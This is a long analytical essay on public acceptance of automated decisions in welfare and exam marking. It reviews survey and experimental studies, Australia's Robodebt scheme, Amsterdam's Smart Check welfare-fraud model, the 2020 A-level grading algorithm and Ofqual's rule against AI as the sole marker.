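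But people generalise too. A credit model might give an applicant an 11% risk of default because about 11 in 100 past borrowers with similar records defaulted. A loan officer who distrusts freelancers also relies on what other people did, but draws on fewer cases and gives no figure that anyone can check. Dealing with a person is not always more dignified, either. An unemployed man may find it easier to list his debts on a website than to recite them at a counter. Binns and colleagues concluded that thinking about the fact that a decision is automated can both raise and ease concerns about justice.

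The style of explanation affected how just a decision seemed mainly when participants could compare several styles. When they saw the same style each time, differences between the scenarios obscured any effect. A refused applicant normally gets a single letter, so better wording alone may not make the refusal seem more just.

### Influence and the feeling of lost control

People may also want a person to decide because they can influence people. An applicant can argue with an official or complain to the official's manager, who can order a change. If software decides, perhaps nobody understands it well enough to correct it, and nobody can take over from it once experienced staff have left. Citizens would then have lost control of decisions the state makes in their name.

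Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, treat this as a problem of delegation. Someone who hands a task to an expert gains the expert's skill but finds it harder to supervise the work, and the more the expert takes over, the harder it becomes to take the task back. They tested how the British public reacts to this risk, analysing answers from 1,198 people recruited through Prolific to resemble the population in sex, age and political affiliation. Each participant read three scenarios, on tax, welfare and bail, and for each one received one of five versions at random. The welfare versions were as follows:

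- **Human:** Officials check documents by hand, often taking four to six weeks, and sometimes make mistakes or reach inconsistent decisions.
- **AI with benefits:** An AI system processes every application, applies the criteria consistently and often approves straightforward cases within 24 hours.
- **Dependency:** The AI brings the same benefits, but the agency has laid off so many officials that the rest can barely check or correct it, and going back would be nearly impossible.
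- **Contestability:** The AI brings the same benefits, but supervisors approve most decisions without meaningful review, and an AI handles the first stage of any appeal.
- **Assessability:** The AI brings the same benefits, but nobody knows what criteria it uses, its developer refuses to disclose them, and refusal letters give only generic reasons.

After each scenario, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with two statements about trusting the government and two about losing control. One of the statements about losing control was that "anonymous forces beyond my control" make decisions affecting their lives. The table gives the averages, some of them calculated from the published differences between versions.

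| Version | Trust, all scenarios | Lost control, all scenarios | Trust, welfare | Lost control, welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.21 | 4.14 | 2.97 | 4.24 |
| AI with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 | 3.64 | 4.47 |
| Dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 | 2.73 | 5.44 |
| Contestability | 2.76 | 5.36 | 2.77 | 5.38 |
| Assessability | 2.66 | 5.43 | 2.57 | 5.58 |

Hearing about the benefits of AI raised trust by half a point but also increased the feeling of lost control, although for welfare alone that increase was small enough to be due to chance. People can apparently welcome a faster service and still feel uneasy about it. The rise in trust is less impressive than it looks, because one of the trust statements was about the government making "quick and good decisions" and participants had just read that the AI was quick.

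The three warnings had much larger effects on control. Among people who read about dependency, 82% felt a lack of control, compared with 45% of those who read about human officials. Depending on the warning, between 66% and 71% of readers wanted the state to use less AI. Trust was also lower than in the human version, though for welfare only the assessability warning had a clear effect, and the drops for dependency and contestability could be due to chance. Trust in the human welfare system was already lower than in the other two scenarios, so it had less room to fall. It may have started lower because participants had just read about claimants waiting weeks for money.

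Wuttke and colleagues infer that agencies risk "failure by success", in which an agency adopts AI for its early benefits and loses public support as people notice the drawbacks. They tested how people react to a description of those drawbacks but did not follow anyone over time, and real claimants might never notice the drawbacks or might get used to them. They also did not ask separately about legitimacy, such as whether the agency had a right to use the system. They treat trust and perceived control as foundations of democratic legitimacy, which is reasonable, but someone can distrust a government and still accept its right to decide.

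A more basic problem is that no version of the scenario described human officials who refused to explain themselves or ignored appeals, although human bureaucracies can also be opaque, irreplaceable and almost impossible to challenge. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the reaction was to AI and how much was to an agency that nobody could hold to account. Some of the wording was also strong. One version left the agency "at the mercy of the AI system", and most people would probably lose some trust in an agency described that way, whether or not AI was involved.

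### When people prefer software

Some people want software to decide because it can't be swayed by liking or disliking someone. Choi and Chao (2024), in *For Me or Against Me?*, cite a 2022 Pew Research Center survey on hiring and performance reviews. Among respondents who saw racial and ethnic discrimination in these areas as a problem, 54% thought AI would make things fairer and 13% thought it would make things worse. Many of the Ada Lovelace Institute's British respondents had a similar hope for loan decisions.

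Choi and Chao also describe an earlier experiment in which people who expected discrimination preferred to be evaluated by an algorithm. The preference disappeared when they learned that such algorithms are trained on past human judgements. They seem to have wanted to escape human prejudice and then realised that the software might reproduce it.

In Bosri's experiment, the 43% or so of participants who said they belonged to a minority group did not favour AI more than others did. Their ratings of AI for mortgages did not differ significantly from other people's, and they found it less acceptable for prison sentences. However, belonging to a minority is only a rough sign that someone expects human bias, and people who expect bias from officials may also expect it from the officials' software.

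Choi and Chao ran six experiments with 2,794 participants, all about decisions in organisations. In the first, business students imagined being interns in a dispute that either a human resources manager or an AI system settled for or against them. Other experiments covered decisions about allocating resources at work and assigning blame. People tended to see a favourable decision as fair whoever had made it. After an unfavourable decision, they thought AI fairer than a person and reacted less negatively to its decision.

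This seems to be because participants saw AI as unemotional and so less likely to hold something against them. Reminding them that AI can be biased reduced its advantage. The first experiment was small, with 177 students left after the researchers excluded 66 who had failed to follow instructions or recall basic details. But the pattern also appeared among working adults in the United States and in a more diverse international sample, for which the researchers had published their analysis plan in advance.

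This seems to conflict with the idea that people simply find human decisions fairer, though the findings may be compatible. In the German and American experiments on banks and mortgages, participants never learned the result. Before applying, someone may imagine an official making an exception for her. After a refusal, she may wonder whether the official disliked her, which she is less likely to wonder about software. She could therefore prefer an official beforehand and still resent a refusal more from an official than from software. The setting could also explain the difference, since a manager who settles a dispute at work may know both sides, whereas a loan officer at a large bank has often never met the applicant.

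If refused applicants assume that software is impartial, some will fail to challenge wrong decisions, so fewer complaints are not necessarily a sign of success. Choi and Chao warn that people who overestimate the fairness of algorithms may unknowingly accept existing inequalities.

### The missing person or the expected errors

Much of the preference for a person could come from worries about mistakes. A claimant who wants an official to consider her circumstances may think the software will get her case wrong, in which case proof that it is more accurate should change her mind. Such proof should not persuade the participant in the mortgage scenario who wrote that "any final decision made by a machine is a bad decision".

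In the later part of Bosri's experiment, participants chose between imperfect versions of the AI system, and their choices suggest that errors matter a great deal to them. In one mortgage question, the system favoured brunettes, and correcting this would make it overcharge some low-risk applicants. Three quarters chose versions that put accurate interest rates first, including 43% who chose strong favouritism with correct rates. When protecting the system from manipulation by staff also made its rates less accurate, 74% put accuracy first. When correcting the favouritism would let the bank work out whether a client belonged to a minority, 60% put privacy ahead of fairness.

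These choices do not show that any particular justification persuades people, because the researchers did not test justifications for using AI or ask again whether the system was acceptable. Nobody knows whether better accuracy or privacy would have raised the 46.2%. The favouritism may also have seemed trivial because it was based on hair colour, and people might answer differently if the system favoured men or white applicants.

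Other evidence suggests that people object to the absence of a person. Most Americans in the Quinnipiac poll still wanted a human to help read medical scans even if AI was more accurate. *Teacher or Artificial Intelligence?*, a study of junior high school students, describes research on undergraduate essays in which students could not reliably tell whether a person or AI had marked their work, but still felt more favourable towards human marking. Their confidence in the marks dropped noticeably once they learned that the marks came from AI. Something in the marking itself may explain part of the preference, but the drop suggests that knowing AI had done the marking mattered too. That knowledge can also make students expect errors, however, since they may reasonably think that AI is more likely to have missed something, even if they can't say what.

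An experiment could separate these explanations if it did more than change the label. Stating error rates, as suggested earlier for surveys, would be a start. But people who picture an official deciding usually also picture someone who listens and can make exceptions, so the comparison would still mix several things. Researchers could describe three ways of deciding on the same emergency payment:

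- Software applies a formula.
- A clerk applies the same formula by hand and cannot depart from it.
- An officer hears the applicant and can depart from the formula.

Each participant would read one description of a decision made by software, a clerk or an officer, with an error rate of either 5 or 10 in 100, chosen at random. Waiting times and rights of appeal would be the same in every description. The software and the clerk differ only in that the clerk is a person, so a difference in acceptance between them at the same error rate would show how much people value simply having a person decide. A difference between the clerk and the officer would show how much people value a hearing and the chance of an exception.

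The results could also show how many extra errors people would tolerate to have a clerk decide. Let *A* be the percentage of participants who accept the process, *P* be 1 for the clerk and 0 for the software, and *E* be the number of errors in 100 cases. A simple model is *A* = *a* + *bP* − *cE*, where *a* is a baseline, *b* is the acceptance gained by having a person decide, and *c* is the acceptance lost with each additional error. If *b* were 6 points and *c* were 2, people would tolerate three more errors in 100 to have a clerk. If *b* were close to zero, people would care little about having a person decide, regardless of accuracy. With about 400 people in each of the six groups, the experiment would have a good chance of detecting a 10-point difference in acceptance between any two groups.

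Giving participants the error rates would work only if they believed them. Someone who reads that software gets 5 cases in 100 wrong may assume it gets 20 wrong, and her distrust would then look like a preference for people. The researchers could ask participants afterwards how many errors they expected, and check whether the gap in acceptance between software and clerk shrinks among those who expected the same number from both.

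They would also have to specify who suffers the errors. Bosri's participants often regarded a biased result as an inaccurate one, and an average can hide bias. An overall error rate of 5 in 100 could mean 4 in 100 for most applicants and 14 in 100 for a minority that makes up a tenth of them. If the software had that pattern and the clerk's rate was 5 in 100 for everyone, a member of the minority could choose the clerk solely to reduce their risk of an error.

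## Deciding who gets benefits

Benefit claimants have stronger reasons than most people to want a person to weigh their needs and circumstances. The state decides their claim, they can't take it to another provider, and they may need the money this week. If those conditions make human judgement valuable, claimants should be less willing than other people to let software decide.

### How claimants' views differ from other people's

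Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and Britain, all recruited through Prolific. In two of the three studies, both from 2022, participants compared a public servant with an AI program that usually decided faster but wrongly refused more applicants. Each participant saw every combination of speed and error, 36 in the American study and 20 in the British one, and marked a preference from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). About half answered for themselves. The rest were claimants guessing how non-claimants would answer, or the reverse, and in Britain they earned 3p for each guess within five points of the other group's true average.

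| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 987 | 1,462 |
| Share who were claimants | 20% | 48% |
| Wait for a public servant's decision | 8 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Extra wrongful refusals that a week's saving offset | 2.4 points | 5 points |
| Claimants' preference for AI, compared with non-claimants' | 5.9 lower | 5.7 lower |
| Non-claimants' guesses about claimants | 6.4 too high | 4.2 too high |
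| Claimants' guesses about non-claimants | 4.8 too low | 0.9 too low (may be chance) |

The British participants seem more willing to accept errors for each week saved, but their wait was four weeks and the other group's was eight. Relative to the length of the wait, the two groups accepted almost the same increase in errors for time saved. Participants may also have read "5% more false rejections" in two different ways. If officials wrongly refuse 30 applicants in 100, it could mean 35 in 100 or 31.5.

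People can be willing to trade accuracy for speed and still prefer officials to the AI. When British participants read that the AI would be exactly as fast and accurate as officials, their average answer was 45.4, slightly in favour of officials. If they believed this, the average reflects their preference for a person when speed and accuracy are equal. Since each week saved offset about five more wrongful refusals per 100 applicants, an AI that was two weeks faster but wrongly refused 10 more applicants in 100 would leave the average about the same. Telling some participants that claimants could appeal to an official made no detectable difference, although 65% in the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey had said that an option to appeal would make them more comfortable with AI.

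Claimants were less keen on AI than non-claimants at every combination. The gap was modest, at about six points out of 100, and individual answers varied much more than that, so many claimants must have been keener than the average non-claimant. In the third study, in December 2024, 800 Americans, half of them claimants, chose between pairs of AI programs, with no option of a human official. Claimants cared almost as much as non-claimants about wrongful refusals but gave only about half as much weight to speed. This is surprising, since people waiting for rent money might be expected to care most about getting it quickly. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about something else that non-claimants overlook. Claimants may instead have doubted that the programs would be as fast as promised.

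Non-claimants overestimated claimants' support for AI. In the American study, their guesses were 6.4 points too high, while the two groups' actual views differed by 5.9 points, so non-claimants roughly assumed that claimants shared their views. American claimants made nearly the same mistake in reverse, underestimating non-claimants' support. British claimants guessed much more accurately, and the evidence that claimants understand non-claimants better than non-claimants understand them comes mainly from that result. British non-claimants who had previously claimed other benefits, or who knew a claimant, did not guess noticeably better than other non-claimants.

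Even a modest gap between claimants and everyone else can make a national poll misleading. Suppose claimants make up a fifth of a country and average 46 on the scale, while everyone else averages 52. The national average is 0.2 × 46 + 0.8 × 52 = 50.8, just on the AI side of the scale, so a minister could truthfully report that the public leans towards automation even though claimants lean towards officials. Surveying more people would not help, because a bigger sample would contain the same small share of claimants. Pollsters have to report claimants' answers separately, and usually have to recruit extra claimants to do so reliably. Non-claimants' views still matter, since they help to pay for the system and some of them will need it one day, but they don't go without money when it wrongly refuses someone.

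None of the programs in these studies was more accurate than officials, so the studies can't show how claimants would respond to software that made fewer mistakes. They also covered only wrongful refusals, not cases where an agency pays a claimant correctly and later mistakenly demands the money back.

### Robodebt's false debts

The Australian government made that error on a large scale between 2015 and 2019, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The software followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. A Royal Commission investigated the scheme, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reproduces at length the commission's overview of how it worked.

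The software compared the income a claimant had declared to the benefits agency with the income employers had reported to the tax office. If the two differed, the agency told the claimant to explain the difference online. If she did not reply, or agreed with the employer's figure, the software divided that figure evenly among the fortnights of the employment period, which was often the whole tax year. For any fortnight in which this average was more than she could earn on full benefit, the software calculated that she had been overpaid.

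The law based entitlement on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. For example, a hypothetical benefit pays A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200. A woman earns A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the tax year and does not claim. She then starts a course, earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights, and correctly receives the full benefit. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

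| Per fortnight | While working | While studying |
|---|---|---|
| Real earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$600 |
| Benefit due on real earnings | None claimed | A$600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | A$200 |

She owes nothing, but the software calculates an overpayment of A$400 for each of the 13 fortnights she was studying. That is A$5,200 in all, and a 10% penalty brings the debt to A$5,720. The employer's total for the year is correct, so if she had answered honestly online, she would have confirmed it and triggered the debt. If the employer had given the exact dates she worked, the software would have spread the money over only the first 13 fortnights and found no overpayment.

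Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. Someone who received this benefit all year and earned A$400 in half the fortnights and nothing in the others should have had A$1,300 deducted. Their average is A$200 a fortnight, so the software would find nothing to deduct. Averaging works only for people with steady earnings, which many claimants don't have. It works especially badly for students, according to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

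Before Robodebt, mismatched figures only prompted staff to look at a case. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They checked the file, contacted the claimant and, if that didn't settle matters, required the employer to give more precise pay records. Under Robodebt, the government planned 866,857 reviews covering three tax years. These would have taken 43 years at the old rate, and the expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. The agency deliberately left its compliance division's phone number off the letters and told officers to send people who got through back to the website.

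In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact. Many had stopped claiming years earlier and may never have received the letter. Those who did receive it had to account for earnings from up to five years before, although the agency's website had advised people to keep payslips for six months. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system. According to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023), the Commission concluded that this phase involved "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts".

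Under the Robodebt scheme, the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). It repaid the money in a 2020 class action settlement, along with A$112 million in compensation, according to Victoria Legal Aid. The Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

The lack of officers was only part of the problem. People chose the averaging rule, and lawyers at the social services department had warned in 2014 that it might not be consistent with the law. In 2015, staff also ran a manual version that relied on the same tax data when people did not respond. A clerk who had to follow the averaging rule would have sent the student the same bill. Under the old process, she could have avoided it, because an officer who asked her employer for pay records would have seen that she had stopped work before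 she claimed.

Robodebt's victims mostly needed an officer to establish what they had earned and when, which wouldn't have taken compassion or the power to bend a rule. Software could do this too if employers reported pay each fortnight. So the case is good evidence for checking facts before demanding money, but weaker evidence that benefits decisions always require human judgement.

The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends, among other things, a clear route to review, plain explanations of how automated decisions work, and publication of the rules so that independent experts can examine them. It also recommends more face-to-face help for vulnerable people, and consultation with frontline staff and welfare groups before the system is changed. The government had consulted no outside welfare groups when it designed Robodebt. The Commission did not ask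 for an official to make every decision.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam consulted on its plan to screen welfare applications with a learned model. After a national scandal over childcare benefits, the city wanted to show that it could use such a model without discriminating. The model, Smart Check, gave each new application a risk score, and the city sent those above a threshold for investigation. It would replace only the caseworkers who picked out suspicious applications. Investigators would still look into each flagged application, with powers to demand bank statements, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. They found no wrongdoing in more than half of the existing investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), so the city hoped that better selection would spare people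 a needless ordeal.

The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. They chose a type of model that people can inspect, and limited it to 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous claims. They left out nationality, gender and age, and tried to leave out characteristics that could stand in for them, such as postcodes.

The city took the plan to its Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others representing claimants. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the council wanted to know whether the model would help or harm her. In March 2022 the council called for the project to stop. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the members objected to risk factors such as year of birth, to the use of so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities, and to the lack of transparency and democratic control.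 They said about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The developers removed age and some other variables and continued the project.

Removing variables could answer only the objection about bias. A more accurate model would still have processed everyone's data to find a few wrongdoers, and the council would still have had no vote on it. The promise that a person would make the final decision didn't satisfy the council either. De Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the members were too emotional about the benefits system ever to agree. That may be true, but people who have been investigated needlessly have good reason to be wary of a new way of choosing whom to investigate. The council's position can't show how many of the city's roughly 35,000 welfare recipients agreed with it.

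The developers also had to decide what "fair" meant, and figures for the original model in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* show why this was difficult. The model flagged about 53 of every 100 non-Dutch applicants, 18 of them wrongly, and about 35 of every 100 Dutch applicants, 14 of them wrongly. Non-Dutch applicants were therefore more likely to face a needless investigation (18% against 14%), but among the people flagged, the Dutch were more likely to have been flagged wrongly (40% against 33%).

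The city chose the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. To correct the bias, the developers changed how much weight each past case had in training. This worked on the chosen measure but widened the gap on the other. It also made the model less fair to full-time parents. If the true rate of problem applications differs between two groups, no adjustment can make an imperfect model fair on every such measure. Someone has to make a political, rather than technical, decision about which measure to use.

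In the summer of 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse Reports found that it flagged more people than the old process, although it was meant to flag fewer, and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. Bias had also returned in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. This new bias was harder to explain than the extra flags, which may have been easy to fix. More than half the training cases had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so the developers had probably set the threshold too low.

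The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account, in which the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false alarms, and the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The journalists' account is easier to check because they had figures for each group and published their working. But the journalists disagree among themselves about whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot, so any comparison with human performance is unreliable. On either account, the city could not justifiably say that the model did not discriminate, which is why the official in charge stopped the project in November 2023.

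Amsterdam then returned to using caseworkers, who had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, according to the city's analysis. Chen, an ethical AI consultant, asks why anyone should hold software to a higher standard than people. One answer is that a model applies the same bias to every application, while caseworkers' biases differ and may partly cancel out. But the city could measure the model's bias within months, whereas nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' biases. Van der Vliet was not surprised by either result. She said the council had always regarded the existing system as discriminatory.

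### What applicants expect from software and caseworkers

Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, interviewed 10 applicants for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps Americans on low incomes buy food. All had been refused at least once. The researchers recruited them through a Reddit forum, and nine had a degree, so the study helps explain applicants' views but cannot show how common they are. Participants tried a chatbot that explained the programme's rules but made no decisions, so their views on software that decides claims are expectations rather than experience.

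Several participants thought a chatbot would spare them embarrassment, because they could ask it anything, all day, without taking up somebody's time or feeling judged. Others looked forward to avoiding an hour on hold or a trip to an office. One participant sent in a year of income records, and after two or three days of review the caseworkers asked for another 24 months' worth. This participant thought AI could cut the process from up to a week to three days.

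Participants also wanted consistency. One said that a caseworker might treat money from a relative as either a loan or income, and that everyone should use the same definition. This person accused a caseworker of falsely recording an income of tens of thousands of dollars, and expected AI to be neutral. But they still preferred to get information from caseworkers because of their experience and foresight.

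Other participants feared that AI would apply rules more strictly and refuse more people. One preferred talking to an official who would "give you an ear" over sending in a form for someone to judge by its parameters. As Jo and colleagues note, a person decides the claim in both cases. The participant wanted a conversation, which an agency could remove while keeping a human decision-maker.

The most useful help in these interviews came from a caseworker who looked for a way to approve a claim. When an applicant had no lease to prove his housing costs, the caseworker suggested another kind of proof, which got him what the rule allowed without changing the rule. Another participant thought a chatbot could give similar help by pointing out expenses that applicants can deduct from their income. The applicant with no lease saw no advantage in having a human record income, age and address, but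 he wanted one for the interview, where people explain their individual circumstances.

Five of the 10 participants accepted the chatbot's answers without checking them, even though the researchers had warned them that it could be wrong. Wrong advice could put someone off making a valid claim, and without applying, that person would have no refusal to challenge.

### Paying automatically and refusing automatically

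Speed is the most obvious argument for automation. In its 2019–20 report, quoted by Dong and colleagues, the Australian agency said it had automated most claims and processed 1.3 million claims for unemployment benefit in 55 days, work that would normally have taken two and a half years. The agency had an interest in presenting this well, and the figure doesn't show how many decisions were correct or how much of the speed came from extra staff. But even a much smaller gain would matter to someone with no income. The Robodebt Commission itself accepted that automation, done well, can make services faster and decisions more consistent, according to CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*.

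Automation could also reach people who never apply. Jo and colleagues cite research in which about half of those eligible for SNAP thought they were ineligible, and 27% of likely eligible people who didn't take part gave stigma as a reason. If an agency already has reliable records of income and household size, software can apply the published rules to identify people who qualify, then pay them or send them an offer. They wouldn't have to understand a form or queue at a counter. De Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to help but had not applied for it.

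Using existing records could also spare people intrusive questions. Until 2007, Amsterdam's policy was to visit every applicant at home. If the agency can confirm an applicant's income from tax records, she has less to prove during a home visit. But she gives up some privacy because the agency has to look through her records, and to award benefits automatically it has to look through the records of people who never applied. The Participation Council objected to this kind of data use for catching fraud. It might have accepted it for paying benefits, but an offer that residents can decline would be safer than assuming so.

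People may well accept automatic awards more readily than automatic refusals. The Johns Hopkins poll is weak evidence for this, since support for a legal right to human help was six points higher for decisions that go against someone than for government services in general. The experiments leave the question open. Kern and colleagues' main analysis didn't test whether automation matters more for cuts than for support. Choi and Chao's participants resented an unfavourable decision less when it came from AI, but their cases were disputes at work, not the loss of money they live on.

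The argument from consequences is stronger. The state can usually afford to pay a claimant by mistake, but a claimant who is wrongly refused may be unable to pay the rent while she waits for a correction. She also has to discover the error and prove it, often with less information than the agency has. It makes sense to let software approve clear cases and have a person consider the rest before any claimant loses money, as long as those cases don't wait weeks for a decision.

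But an award can also be a partial refusal. If software awards £250 to a woman entitled to £300, she is denied £50 and may not notice. A mistaken award can also turn into a debt. Suppose an agency automatically pays £250 a month to a man entitled to £150. After a year, it can claim back £1,200 that he never asked for and has probably spent. Automatic payment is much better for claimants if the agency agrees to bear the cost of its own mistakes, at least when the claimant had no reason to suspect one.

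In Britain, according to the DWP's July 2025 assessment, staff make the final decision on advance requests that its risk-scoring model flags. Separate, simpler software calculates awards using fixed rules, and software of this kind produced Robodebt's debts.

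## Marking exams

Benefit claimants often want an official to consider their circumstances, but an examiner marking a history essay should ignore the writer's poverty or charm, and normally doesn't know who the writer is. If people still want a person to mark exams, a wish for mercy can't be the main reason. They may instead believe that a grade should rest on an expert's judgement of the student's own work.

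People tend to use "AI grading" to mean marking, checking or predicting grades with software. These uses differ in whether the grade depends on the student's own work and whether an expert judges that work. Suppose Amina is studying A-level history. In marking, software reads her exam essay and gives it 17 out of 25. Her own work still determines the mark, but no expert has judged it. In checking, an examiner gives the essay 17 and software gives it 11. The board can then ask a second examiner to read it, so an expert still decides. In prediction, Amina never sits the exam and software works out her grade from her school's past results, so there is no exam answer for anyone to judge.

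### A-level grades in 2020

The best-known British dispute was about the grades predicted for students after the government cancelled the summer 2020 exams because of the pandemic. For each A-level subject, teachers sent in the grade they thought each student would have achieved and ranked the students from strongest to weakest. Ofqual expected the teachers' grades to be too generous, so the exam boards put them through a statistical model.

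For a large class, the model started from the school's results in that subject in recent years. It adjusted them for how the current students had done in earlier exams compared with their predecessors, then assigned the resulting grades in rank order. Suppose it gave a class of 20 two As, six Bs, eight Cs and four Ds. The student ranked third got a B, even if her teacher was sure she deserved an A and her essays supported this. At a school with a better record, the model might have assigned five As, and the student ranked third would have got one.

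A model like this can predict a school's overall results correctly and still give many of its students the wrong marks, much as Robodebt could start with a person's correct annual income and get their income for every fortnight wrong. It also favoured small classes. These had too little past data for the method to work, so the boards relied on teachers' grades instead. Private schools benefited more from this because they had more small classes.

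In England, the model lowered about 39% of the grades that teachers had submitted. Raconteur's *Questioning the role of AI in exam marking* puts the figure at more than 40% of students, which may be the same number rounded up or a count of students rather than grades. The results came out on 13 August. Students protested outside the Department for Education, and four days later the government gave in and let each student keep the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, blamed a "mutant algorithm".

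The protests are good evidence that people object to grades that depend on how earlier students at the same school performed, but weaker evidence that people want a human to decide. Teachers had seen their students' work, but their grades were also predictions, and they were higher than the model's. After the reversal, well over a third of grades were A or A*, compared with about a quarter in 2019. Students who gained a university place from the change had a reason to prefer it, however the grades were predicted. If the model had given higher grades than the teachers, far fewer students might have protested.

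Shortly afterwards, YouGov surveyed over 2,000 UK adults for BCS, the professional body for IT. Of these, 53% said they had no faith in any organisation to use algorithms when making judgements about them. Only 7% trusted the education sector to do so, compared with 16% for financial services.

The exam results may not explain the 7%, since social services and the armed forces, which had no part in the grading, also scored 7%. The poll has no earlier figure for comparison, so it can't show how much trust fell that August. Among those aged 18 to 24, the adults closest in age to the students affected, 16% trusted the education sector's use of algorithms, compared with 5% of those over 55.

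The grading model used conventional statistics and did not analyse exam answers, but Raconteur reports that its failure put a study of AI marking on hold. Ofqual had invited schools to send in student essays for that study in January 2020.

### How much judgement marking takes

Marking at least starts from the student's own work, so any objection to software must concern the expert judgement. Some questions need very little judgement at the time of marking. Williamson's working paper for Ofqual distinguishes three kinds of mark scheme. One gives a single correct answer, as in multiple choice. Another lists points that each earn a mark. The third describes levels of performance, and the examiner decides which description best fits an essay and picks a mark within that level.

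Few people mind a machine scoring a multiple-choice paper, perhaps because experts have already used their judgement in writing the questions and answer key, and marking only requires checking answers against that key. For an essay, much of the judgement comes when an examiner reads it. Ofqual made a similar distinction in its 2024 policy, which did not count software as AI if it only applied fixed marking rules set by experts.

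Answers to the same question also need different amounts of judgement. Williamson reviews research suggesting that examiners can often mark a good short answer by matching it to the mark scheme, but have to think harder about a long or unexpected one. An exam board might therefore let software mark the routine answers and send the rest to people. Williamson warns that this could be unfair, because candidates marked by software would in practice face slightly different criteria from those marked by people.

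Williamson argues that no current AI system exercises academic judgement. She takes judgement to involve deliberation about what another person has understood, and says that even a poor examiner can understand the sentences in an answer, while current systems cannot. This is partly a matter of definition, and a system could lack judgement in this sense and still give the right marks. Williamson also acknowledges that examiners cannot give a complete and faithful account of how they reach their own marks. But an examiner who understands a surprising answer can use that understanding to mark it when the mark scheme doesn't cover it.

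The five kinds of marking software described at the start differ in how well people can explain or predict what they do. The table is based on Williamson's comparison.

| System | Can an expert explain the mark? | Same mark for the same answer every time? | Where bias could come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scoring rule | Yes | Yes | The people who wrote the rule |
| Features chosen by designers | Yes | Yes | Past examiners' marks |
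| Deep neural network trained on marked answers | No | Yes | Past examiners' marks |
| Language model trained further on marked answers | No | Not necessarily | Past marks and the model's original training text |
| Language model given the mark scheme | No | Not necessarily | The model's original training text |

The general-purpose systems in the bottom row are the most attractive to exam boards, because one model could mark every subject, but they are also the hardest to explain. Systems trained on answers to a particular essay question still tend to mark it better.

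### Why agreement with examiners is not enough

Companies usually justify their marking software by showing that its marks agree with examiners'. Williamson, drawing on long-standing guidance from testing organisations, argues that this agreement is necessary but does not prove that the software measures what the exam is meant to measure.

If students who know more history also write more, a program that marked essays by counting words would agree with examiners fairly often without measuring any knowledge of history. Once students learned how it worked, they would pad their essays and its marks would no longer match the examiners'. No exam board would use such a crude program, but a neural network may rely on something just as irrelevant that nobody has noticed. Williamson gives the example of a system that bases its mark on only the first half of an essay. Ofqual's rules require marking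 to take account of all the admissible evidence, but a board can't be sure that software given the whole essay used all of it. The board could rewrite the second half of some essays and see whether the marks changed, though this would detect only the faults it thought to test for.

Agreement between software's marks and examiners' marks supports the claim that the software can predict examiners' marks, but not that it can improve on them. If examiners undervalue a particular style of writing, software whose marks match theirs perfectly will undervalue it too.

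When two examiners differ, the cause is often a quirk of one of them, but software may differ from examiners in the same direction for a whole group, for example by punishing spelling mistakes more heavily in essays by students who are still learning English. An overall agreement rate could hide this. *Ofqual boss* (Bauckham, 2026), an article in the magazine Tes by England's chief exams regulator, cites a study by Johnson and Zhang in which a scoring algorithm "appeared to be treating different race/ethnicity groups differently". Boards can check for such gaps by comparing software's marks with examiners' marks separately for each group, provided they know which group each candidate belongs to and the examiners are not biased themselves.

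Williamson concludes that current evidence does not support a general case for AI marking in high-stakes qualifications. She does not rule out particular uses, but wants evidence specific to each qualification, its questions and its candidates. This standard is demanding but reasonable if a system's success on one task is a poor guide to its performance on the next. She cites studies in which swapping a word for a synonym changed how AI systems performed.

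### The rule against AI as the sole marker

Ofqual told exam boards in September 2023 that they could not use AI as the sole marker, according to Tes' *Exams*. Ofqual defines an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", as Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* explains. Software therefore cannot be an assessor, however accurate it is. Ofqual also cited bias, inaccuracy and lack of transparency, which better technology might one day fix. Even then, Ofqual would have to change its rules before a board could do without examiners.

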